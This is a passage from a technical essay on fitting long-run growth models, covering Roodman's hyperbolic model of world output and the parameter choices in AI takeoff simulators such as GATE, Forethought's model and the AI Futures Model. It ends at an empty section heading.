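| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 6.4% |

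A formal test decisively rejects constant exponential growth in every sample. Roodman mildly prefers the sample in the last row, which leaves out the period before modern language, when ideas may have spread much more slowly. It also leaves out most of the annual data, in which output dips and then returns to trend. The model has no such cycles, so they could bias the estimate of B downwards.

The second reason is somewhat doubtful. Roodman notes that a correct model would need no adjustment for the spacing of the readings. But dropping the annual figures moves the median explosion year from 2073 to 2047, so the model is wrong about something that annual data reveal. Business cycles may be only part of the problem. Annual data also show that modern growth is very smooth, and because B controls the noise, the model can match smooth growth at high GWP only by lowering B.

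The size of the fitted shocks supports this explanation. In the model, annual growth has a standard deviation of σ·Y^(B/2), which under the preferred fit is about 5 percentage points in 1950 and 10 in 2019. In Roodman's own series, annual growth from 1951 to 2019 had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

The early figures matter for a different question, which is how likely an economy is to take off at all. With Deevey's figures and annual data, the fitted model gives a 98% chance that a human economy starting at its size of a million years ago never takes off. Starting from 10,000 BCE with the preferred sample, the chance of no takeoff is about one in six billion. Roodman notes that the 98% figure need not contradict the historical record, because only a species that took off could study its own takeoff.

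### A check on present-day growth

The formula 1/(B·g₀) gives a quick check of the preferred fit. With B = 0.55 and a median explosion 28 years after 2019, it implies 2019 growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. The fitted parameters give a similar rate. With s = 0.000147 and GWP of 73,640 billion dollars, s·Y^B is 7.1%, or 6.4% after correcting for random shocks, which raise the average path above the typical one.

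GWP grew 2.9% in 2019 and averaged 3.6% a year from 2010. The fit implies about twice that growth because the model calculates the growth rate only from the level of GWP, not from how fast the economy has been growing. If B is right but the projection starts from the recorded growth rate, GWP becomes infinite in about 2070 (at 3.6%) or 2081 (at 2.9%). Treating 2047 as the date implied by history assumes that the world economy was about to make up for decades of slower growth.

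A forecast from 2010 shows the same gap. Starting from GWP of $54 trillion, the preferred fit gives a central forecast of about $94 trillion for 2019, against a recorded $74 trillion. About a quarter of simulated paths end below the recorded figure, but almost none would if the fitted shocks were as small as those on record.

### Stress tests and failed checks

Roodman first tested whether errors in the old data drive the result. Dividing every GWP figure by e^h, which cuts the oldest to 37% of their value and barely changes the newest, lowers B to 0.492 and moves the median explosion date to 2050. Multiplying by e^h raises B to 0.616 and gives 2043. These changes are small, but each test shifts all the figures in the same direction. Neither covers the case where one figure is too high and the next too low, which would distort the growth between them.

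The second test used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who estimated early incomes differently and added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. DeLong's series ends in 2000, so Roodman ended the main series there too. The median explosion year was then 2031 with the main series and 2022 with DeLong's.

The year 2022 has passed without an explosion. That alone would not refute the model, which gave a 50% chance of a later date. But by the same formula, a median of 2022 with B = 0.517 implies growth of about 9% in 2000 and 19% by 2012, whereas recorded growth was 4.9% and 3.5%. The predicted date also slipped within Roodman's own series. The median date was 31 years ahead with data to 2000 and 28 years ahead with data to 2019, a delay of 16 years.

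Roodman checks the model's fit with a method like the rank test in simulation-based calibration, but applied to real data. For each observation, he finds its percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation, then tests whether the percentiles are evenly spread and independent. Both samples with annual data fail the test of even spread. The two with data by decade pass, though Roodman suspects they have too few observations to fail. All four samples fail the test of independence, with p-values below 0.01.

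In the preferred fit, the percentiles of observed GWP climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960. Roodman repeated the exercise using only data from before each observation, which is a fairer test of a forecast. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), reports that GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, with 1870 and 1913 also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than earlier data implied, and slower in the recent past. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's figures, also notes that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend.

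Fitting the model to world population gives a B of 0.558, close to the figure for GWP, but moves the median explosion to 2175 because births have fallen so much. Fitting it to world income per head gives a median explosion of 2028, but a typical history simulated from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6800 BCE. Roodman considers the model ill-suited to income per head, which stayed nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply.

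### Exponential eras instead of one curve

Hanson (2000) looked for very large changes in growth by treating long-run output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own size and growth rate. The growth rate of the total is the average of these rates, weighted by each term's share of output. A slower term dominates for a long time, until a faster one overtakes it and total growth rises to a higher plateau. Hanson's terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry.

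A sum of exponentials fits the stepped look of the record better than one smooth curve, and with finitely many terms it never reaches infinity. But each term needs two parameters, and with only a few eras of data, a modeler can make nearly any number of steps fit. Hanson still extrapolated from the past transitions to a next era in which output doubles within days or weeks. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman argues that repeating the extrapolation leads to ever shorter doubling times and so to a singularity. That is a fair point about Hanson's extrapolation, but someone can accept the stepped history without expecting another step.

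### The quality of ancient data

The most damaging objection concerns the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the main estimates of premodern population, including several from archaeology, and found most of them extremely unreliable. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman takes population for those dates from the same atlas as Kremer, so seven points in his series probably share that origin. Garfinkel concludes that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration over 10,000 years.

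An error in just one of Roodman's population figures could make growth appear to accelerate. The figures rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so annual growth increases from 0.037% in the first period to 0.064% in the second. If the true population in 1 CE was 1.5 times as large, which is well within the ±75% range, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears.

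The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE may be too noisy to use, but argued that dropping them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against a steady acceleration. Growth in that period was slower than a smooth acceleration would predict. Christiano also argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that three separate exponentials have more parameters and so should have a lower prior probability.

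Roodman replies that Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which is Kremer's case of B = 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinite output in finite time, and Roodman's estimates are nearer 0.5. He also argues that a claim about which curve fits better means little without a stated distribution for the errors, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

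Roodman's first point is correct, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the data, because errors in ancient population estimates can produce a positive B as easily as a B of 1. His second point also applies to his own paper, because the rival model he formally rejects is constant growth throughout history, which hardly anyone defends. A fairer test would give a one-off-jump model the same kind of noise, fit both models to data up to several cut-off dates, and score their forecasts. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which leans towards acceleration, calls the past data a reasonable "though ambiguous" fit.

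### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation for long-run acceleration is that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Kremer turned this into equations. Suppose output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. If population grows until income per head is back at subsistence, A·P^(α−1) stays constant, so population grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is too, and B = 1.

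The loop depends on richer societies having more children. Since about 1950, the world's fertility rate has fallen from 5 births per woman to 2.5, even though incomes rose. This shift to smaller families, called the demographic transition, explains why growth stopped accelerating without assuming that ideas ran out. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson notes that income per head in the richest economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson still considers growth above 30% a year plausible this century, because idea-driven growth models imply that sufficiently advanced AI could cause it. Machines that do research would restore the loop by letting output buy more researchers again.

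If this account is right, Roodman's curve describes a mechanism that has already stopped working, and extending it to 2047 assumes that something restores it. Roodman takes the curve's infinity as a sign of instability and names AI as the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. He also shows that the instability could lead to collapse. In a simulation with several inputs, where economic activity used up natural resources that replenish slowly, output took off as before, then fell sharply as the resources ran out.

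### Separating population from technology

A simulator that could represent the demographic transition would have to track population and technology separately. It would need at least three equations, one for output, one for technology, and one for population growth that rises with income at first and falls once people are rich. The research law can serve for technology, with population as the research input:

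growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · P^λ

While income per head stays at subsistence, A is proportional to P^(1−α), and substituting that into the law gives a population growth rate proportional to P^(λ − β(1−α)). The exponent B is therefore λ − β(1−α), and pre-industrial data determine only this combination. With α = 2/3 and the estimate of 0.56 for population, the pairs (λ = 0.56, β = 0) and (λ = 1, β = 1.3) fit that era equally well. Once population stops growing, the first pair gives steady technological growth, while under the second each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by almost 60%. Only data from the period since the demographic transition, when population and technology stopped moving together, could distinguish the two pairs.

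Such a simulator would also need the right starting values. Roodman simulated a four-input economy without random shocks, in which the growth of technology, capital, population and human capital depends on output. The equations have no general closed-form solution. The economy exploded around 1800 when technology, capital and human capital each started at 0.03117, but decayed when they started at 0.03107. Roodman called adding randomness to this model technically daunting and left it for future work.

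The likelihood could probably no longer be written down, for two reasons. First, Feller's formula covers a single variable with one special kind of noise, and no comparable formula is known for two interacting variables with nonlinear growth, so the likelihood would again require an integral over every path between readings. Second, technology is not recorded. An analyst could calculate it from the output equation for any given α if population and income were known exactly, but before 1500 most incomes are interpolated and the population figures may be wrong by half or more, so the true state is hidden at almost every date.

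Losing the likelihood would be manageable. A run of 12,000 yearly steps with two variables takes a small fraction of a second, except near an explosion, where the steps must shrink. An analyst could therefore do the millions of runs that approximate Bayesian computation needs, or train a neural network to estimate the posterior. With so few variables, an analyst could also estimate the likelihood directly by simulating many paths from one observation to the next and weighting each by how well it matches the data. With any of these methods, the simulator should add measurement errors of the size indicated by HYDE, and incomes should be compared only at dates for which Maddison gives an estimate.

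## How AI takeoff simulators get their parameter values

Roodman's growth model has four parameters, which can be fitted to estimates spanning thousands of years. Simulators of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it, often have many more parameters, and most of what they describe has not happened yet. Their builders therefore set many values one at a time. They measure some, take some from research on other subjects, solve for some so that the simulation starts from the right conditions, and guess the rest.

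### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, while at Open Philanthropy. It extends a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Both measure AI progress by effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software.

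According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's simulator divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. The share of automated tasks and the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers determine the research input. A version of the research law turns that input into better software, which raises effective compute again.

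Davidson used data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 to estimate that the returns to hardware research were about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. He had no such data for other inputs. His median for the computation needed to train an AI that could do nearly everything people can do, often called AGI, was 10^36 FLOP. He also had to choose the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do all of them.

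With Davidson's settings, the simulator's forecast for AGI was 2040. Compute and software then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update does not test the assumption about how much effective compute is needed to train AGI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a training requirement ten times as high would delay AGI by only about a year, but estimates of the requirement differ by many factors of ten.

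### The inputs to GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies a similar approach to the whole economy. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI, and GATE works in a loop:

1. Investment buys computing hardware, with costs that rise steeply if the stock expands quickly.
2. Research spending improves hardware and software, each through its own research law, and progress slows to nothing as each approaches a ceiling.
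3. The more effective compute goes into training, the larger the share of tasks AI can do. This share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%.
4. Human workers, AI and capital produce output, and an imaginary planner divides it between consumption and further investment so as to maximise people's long-run welfare.

The basic simulator draws no random numbers. Epoch AI lists 35 inputs that a user can vary, not counting optional extras, with a default value and a range for each. The table shows where some of the defaults come from.

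| Input | Default | Range | Source of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | Measured, from World Bank data |
| Operations per year per dollar of hardware | 10^18 | 10^17–10^19 | Measured, from the speed and price of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| How easily one task replaces another (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Borrowed, from studies of capital replacing labour |
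| Training compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33–10^41 | Borrowed, from Cotra's brain comparison |
| Productivity constant for software research (θ_S) | 0.0307 | 0.001–1,000 | Solved for |
| Ceiling on software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10^4 | 50–10^8 | Guessed |
| Steepness of the cost of expanding compute quickly | 4 | 3–5 | Guessed, as higher than the 2 used for ordinary capital |

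The borrowed values may be right, but they are more uncertain than the original studies suggest, because the results may not carry over. Even the rate at which AI chips wear out, 30% a year, comes from a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

The training requirement strongly affects the predicted timeline. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and all else were equal, it would reach 10^33 in about 2032, the default of 10^36.5 in about 2036, and 10^41 in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE itself predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

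Epoch AI calls the software ceiling "highly speculative" and gives three rough arguments for estimating it. An argument from image recognition suggests that software could become about 10^10 times as efficient, and a comparison with the human brain suggests 10^12. Assuming that the past decade's progress will repeat once gives 10^4. The table of inputs uses 10^4, while the accompanying text gives 10^5.

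### GATE's software parameters, worked through

The software version of the research law in GATE is

growth rate of S = θ_S · S^(−φ_S) · I^(λ_S)

S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025, and I is annual spending on software research in dollars. φ_S is GATE's notation for the exponent β.

Epoch AI starts from the estimate of about 0.4 for λ that Erdil and colleagues obtained from the chess program Stockfish. That figure describes the effect of extra research labour, but the input in GATE is money. Extra money buys less than proportionally more labour, so Epoch AI multiplies by 0.35, the assumed percentage rise in labour for each 1% rise in spending:

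λ_S = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

This is why both numbers appear. The law of motion uses 0.14, and the calculation of φ_S uses 0.4 because the published estimates of returns to research also refer to labour. Epoch AI takes those returns to be about 1.25 across several kinds of software, so

φ_S = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32

The table of software inputs gives λ_S a default of 0.0625 and a range that starts at 0.14. These two values are almost certainly swapped, because the hardware table has a default of 0.14 and a range that starts at 0.0625, and 0.0625 is the low case (0.25 × 0.25).

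Mixing sources this way produces a pair of exponents that no single data set supports. The Stockfish data alone gave a β of 0.48 instead of 0.32. By the time software is 100 times as efficient, a β of 0.48 slows progress about twice as much as a β of 0.32.

The factor of 0.35 is plausible while money has to attract a limited supply of skilled people, but GATE's default keeps it even after the simulated economy has automated most other work. If AI did the research, doubling spending might buy nearly twice as much labour, and λ_S would move towards 0.4. The default returns to research are about 0.44 (0.14/0.32) measured against spending, compared with 1.25 measured against labour. Epoch AI does let users raise λ_S as far as 1.

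The last step is the constant θ_S. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency initially grows 70% a year in continuous terms, which means it doubles about once a year, and that spending is $5 billion. Rearranging the law gives

θ_S = 0.7 × 1^0.32 × (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.14) = 0.7 × 0.0439 = 0.0307

The simulated software then starts out growing at the rate seen in recent data. This match is not evidence for the simulator, because some value of θ_S would produce it whatever the other numbers were. For example, Epoch AI's calculation uses $5 billion for initial spending, but the text above it gives $10 billion. Using $10 billion would change θ_S to 0.0279, and using λ_S = 0.4 would change it to 0.00009. Growth would start at 70% in both cases.

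These versions agree at the start but not afterwards. If spending rose tenfold at once, software would double every 8.6 months with λ_S = 0.14, and every 4.7 months with λ_S = 0.4.

The ceiling has an equally large effect later on. If spending stayed at its starting level, software that had become 100 times as efficient would improve 8% a year under a ceiling of 10^4 and 12% a year under a ceiling of 10^8. Under the lowest ceiling in the range, software could never become 100 times as efficient.

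### Forethought's four parameters

Forethought, a research group that Davidson later joined, simulates a narrower question in far less detail. Its simulator begins when AI can do all AI research and asks how fast software then improves if the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Research input combines AI labour, which grows in proportion to software, with compute for experiments, which does not grow. The research law then implies that each doubling of software takes

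2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns to research, and p says how much progress speeds up when AI labour increases. Both already include a reduction for the fixed supply of experiment compute. With the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the previous one. As software approaches its ceiling, r falls towards zero and progress slows.

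A user has to supply four numbers, and Forethought draws each at random from a range:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of a few AI researchers and a simple formula |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | An estimate from computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Guesses about how far learning can improve on the brain |
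| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values for duplicated effort and the role of compute |

The value of r has the best evidence behind it and shows how much judgement can still enter. Forethought begins with Erdil and colleagues' median of about 1.4 for computer vision, then makes these changes:

1. Better software also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper to run. Small experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity by about 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which gives 2.8.
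2. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise r to about 4.
3. Past progress also benefited from growing compute for experiments, which the scenario rules out. This lowers r to about 3.
4. Researchers could previously look for methods suited to ever larger hardware. An estimate that allows for this has efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every 9, so r becomes 3 × 9/16, or about 1.7.
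5. Returns should worsen as software nears its ceiling, which takes off a further 0.5 by 2030 and leaves 1.2.

The final value is close to the starting value only because large adjustments cancel out. The upward adjustments alone would give about 4, and the downward ones alone about 0.4. Each adjustment has a reasonable argument behind it, but a reader who doubted just one could reach a very different value.

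The range chosen for r largely determines one of the headline results, Forethought's probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. An equally wide range centred on 0.4 would have given a probability of about 10%, and one centred on 4 would have given 100%.

The simulations compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year in 57% of draws, and at least ten years in 18%. Forethought says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and that guesswork significantly influences the results. It also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before automating it fully, and another in which new systems take time to train. Both led to the same broad conclusion, which is evidence that these two choices matter less than the parameter ranges. Both versions assume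 that recent trends continue smoothly.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its simulator in December 2025. The simulator uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead of a brain comparison. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

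The simulation has three stages. The first extrapolates AI's time horizon to the point where AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company. The second estimates how long AI then takes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The third follows AI's progress towards the limits of intelligence once it does all the research. In every stage, coding labour, experiment compute and research taste combine to improve software, which raises effective compute and makes AI better at coding and research taste.

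In the third stage, three estimates determine whether research taste alone could sustain an acceleration: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find. With median values, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

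The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The time horizons are measurements, and historical data on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability inform the estimate for research taste. But nobody has observed how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether a month would be enough or it would take 100 years. Those two answers are about ten doublings apart, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice between them moves the forecast date by more than three years.

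The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Switching to an exponential trend, with the same current doubling time and all his other values unchanged, delays the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the more recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

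### Why the forecast moved

The group's earlier simulator accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. With median parameters, that simulator put the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed shape of the trend. The new one puts it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

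| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Adding experiment compute as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. The old simulator had left out diminishing returns to software research, so permanently doubling research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software forever. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the superhuman level. A posterior over the old simulator's parameters would not have accounted for either mistake.

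The pseudonymous critic titotal had already criticized the earlier simulator in June 2025. One main objection was that its faster-than-exponential option had little support in theory or in METR's data and largely determined the result in advance. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Reaching a target ten doublings away takes 29 months, and reaching one 20 doublings away takes 40. Making the starting horizon 1,000 times shorter adds about ten doublings, so it delays the result by only about 10 months, compared with 45 months under steady exponential growth.

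Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland replied that titotal had found some mistakes, which they would mostly fix, but that they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The later simulator keeps the faster-than-exponential trend as its central case and lets users choose an exponential one. Their reply is a reasonable defence of that possibility, since a wide forecast can hold up despite errors in the simulator behind it, but a weaker defence of the simulator's median, which moved by years once the group corrected the structure.

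When Lifland states his own view, he now adds about a year and a half to the new simulator's median timeline, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. This adjustment serves the same purpose as the discrepancy term in an emulator. A correction in January 2026 had also moved the simulated dates slightly later.

### A calibration by simulated moments

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a 2026 Research Square preprint, comes closer to a formal fit. In its growth model, AI capital adds to the work of human researchers. Each unit of this capital becomes more productive as compute accumulates, but reaches full productivity only when the total stock passes a threshold.

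The preprint takes six standard economic values, such as the capital share, mainly from earlier studies. A regression across 131 AI models then estimates how benchmark scores rise with training compute. Simulated moments supplies the remaining four parameters:

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Research efficiency of AI capital | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Threshold stock of AI capital | 3.0 million | 0.5 million |
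| Share of AI investment that becomes useful capital | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Annual depreciation of AI capital | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The six targets are mostly not observations:

- AI's share of research effort is 41%, a figure based on expert surveys and results on individual tasks.
- Productivity growth starts at 4.6% a year, several times the historical rate, to represent an acceleration that AI is supposed to have caused.
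- The starting stocks of AI capital and compute are set to convenient units.
- The economy crosses the threshold after 45 to 47 years, a figure taken from projections.
- Productivity growth after 80 years is 5.8% to 6.1%, a figure taken from expert forecasts.

The preprint contradicts itself about the two forecasts. One passage says the fit did not target them, while another says the crossing time determines the threshold and final growth determines depreciation. If the fit did target them, the model reproduces them because the analyst put them in. If it did not, two substantive targets remain, too few to determine all four parameters.

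The standard errors have a similar problem. They come from adding 10% random noise to each target and refitting 500 times, so they reflect the assumed 10% and would double if it were 20%. The 2050 forecast uses these standard errors and puts productivity growth at 4.2% a year, with a range of 3.5% to 5.4%. That range is too narrow given how little anyone knows about the economy in 25 years.

Run from 2020 as a check against the recent past, the model gives productivity growth of 1.0% in 2024, close to the benchmark of 1.1%. But the same calibration starts from growth of 4.6% in 2025, so both figures can hold only if growth more than quadrupled within about a year.

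## What fitting an AI growth simulator would show

The builders of takeoff simulators set most of the parameters one at a time. An analyst could instead fit all the parameters of a smaller simulator together to the record of AI progress, and see which ones the record determines. This simulator would need only the research law, a rule for combining labour with compute, and a term for the research that AI does.

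### The simulator

The simulator tracks software efficiency, A, month by month from 2012 to 2026:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · R^λ · shock
R = [w · N^p + (1 − w) · E^p]^(1/p), where p = (η − 1)/η
N = H + m · A · Q

R is research effort, which combines labour, N, with compute for experiments, E. The weight w sets how much labour matters, and η is the elasticity of substitution. When η = 1, the second line becomes R = N^w · E^(1−w). Labour is the number of human researchers, H, plus the work of AI researchers. That work rises with Q, the compute that runs them, and with A, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. The constant m converts this work into human equivalents, and through it better software speeds up further software research.

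Nobody observes A directly, so the simulator must also produce two quantities that people record. One is an estimate of A with a random error. The other is METR's time horizon, whose logarithm the simulator sets to a + b · log(A · T) plus an error, where T is the compute used to train the leading model.

The fit therefore has eight parameters (c, β, λ, w, η, m, a and b), plus the sizes of the shocks and the two errors. Because A is hidden, the likelihood is again an integral over its possible paths. But a run has fewer than 180 steps, so 100,000 runs would take minutes, and the fit is limited by the data rather than by computing time.

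### The record as of late 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates for most of these inputs and lists their weaknesses. The table adds the efficiency figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a figure Anthropic published in September 2026 for AI's share of its own research.

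| Series | Period | Rate of change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training notable models | From 2010 | 4–5× a year | Few figures for models released after 2024 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2022–2025 | 2–3× a year | Counts all employees, not just researchers |
| AI chips worldwide, as a proxy for experiment compute | Recent years | 3.3× a year | Does not show how laboratories divide their chips |
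| Compute that runs AI researchers | Six months to July 2026 | 100-fold rise in its share of OpenAI's research compute | No published level |
| Research spending | Single years | Unknown | No price index for AI research |
| Software efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of training | 2012–2023 | 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.8–6.3×) | Ends before the recent models |
| Software efficiency across all stages of training | Recent years | 3.5× or 10× a year | The two estimates differ almost threefold |
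| Efficiency of running a model at a fixed score on science questions | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5–6.8×) | Inferred from the prices of a few open models |
| Time horizon | From 2019 | Doubles every 196, 131 or 89 days | Depends on the starting date |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its Claude models lead | February to August 2026 | From under 1% to 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

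The three doubling times for the time horizon come from the same METR release. They cover the data since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, and correspond to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. Either progress has sped up or the short windows are misleading, and the simulator has to allow for both. In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the series becomes unreliable just as AI may have begun to contribute substantially to research.

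Anthropic's share is even harder to use. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals. The share of tasks also does not measure how much faster the research went, so the simulator would need another parameter to connect the two.

### Priors, runs and tests

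The data mostly constrain r, so the analyst can put priors on r and λ and set β = λ/r. The prior for η should give equal probability to values above and below 1, because below 1 a fixed stock of compute caps research effort.

A laboratory that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's contribution, so spending shares are a rough guide to w, though estimates of them differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, which suggests w ≈ 0.33. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the payroll share of American research and development organisations, about 0.8, which it takes from industry accounts instead of fitting. With w at 0.8, computing power that doubles every two years is roughly consistent with AI papers and patents that double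 every ten. The prior for w should cover at least the range from 0.3 to 0.8.

The analyst then simulates 100,000 histories with the same gaps and errors as the real one, including time horizon measurements that stop at 16 hours, and trains a posterior network on them. To test the network's coverage, the analyst applies it to 200 more simulated histories. The analyst also compares the posterior with the prior for each parameter, because a method that just returns the prior would pass the coverage test. Finally, the analyst refits the simulator to data up to the end of 2024 and scores its forecasts of 2025 and 2026.

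The sources discussed here include no such fit, but simple arithmetic with the published growth rates shows where one would succeed and where it would return little more than the prior.

### Replacing compute with labour

The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed. Here w is one half, and labour and compute each start at one unit.

| Elasticity of substitution, η | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Labour rises a hundredfold |
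|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Infinite | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

For η = 0.5, p is −1, so doubling labour gives an effort of 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5) = 1.33. However much labour grows, effort cannot exceed 1/0.5 = 2. With infinite substitution, effort is the average of the two inputs.

The cases barely differ when labour doubles, and the difference is even smaller in the software progress we can observe. If λ is 0.4, about the value for Stockfish, doubling labour speeds up software progress by 12% when η is 0.5 and by 18% when η is infinite. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds it up by factors of 1.3 and 4.8, respectively. To tell the cases apart after a doubling, an analyst would need to measure growth to within a few per cent, but the interval for average growth in pretraining efficiency runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

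*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to estimate η from the choices laboratories made. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that minimises its costs should use more compute per worker as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Compute and labour are substitutes (η above 1) if a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises compute per worker by more than 1%, and complements if the rise is smaller.

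Their first version measures compute in arithmetic operations and gives an elasticity η of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per worker rose even faster. The second counts the experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest model and gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, so the sensible reading is zero, meaning that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because the compute needed for a frontier model grew faster than the price of compute fell, so frontier-sized experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Spending shifted from staff towards compute, which looks like substitution if compute became cheaper and complementarity if it became more expensive.

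The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that under this assumption the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of η depends only on how headcount responded to relative prices at a given level of training compute. Headcount hardly responded, which may reflect how laboratories hire more than what research needs.

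Adding training compute to the regression lowered the first version's estimate of η from 2.58 to about zero, but the estimate should not have changed if that version were correct. Laboratories may have bought more compute per worker because bigger models worked better, regardless of the price of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Fitting the simulator would therefore barely change the prior for η.

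### Inputs that grew together

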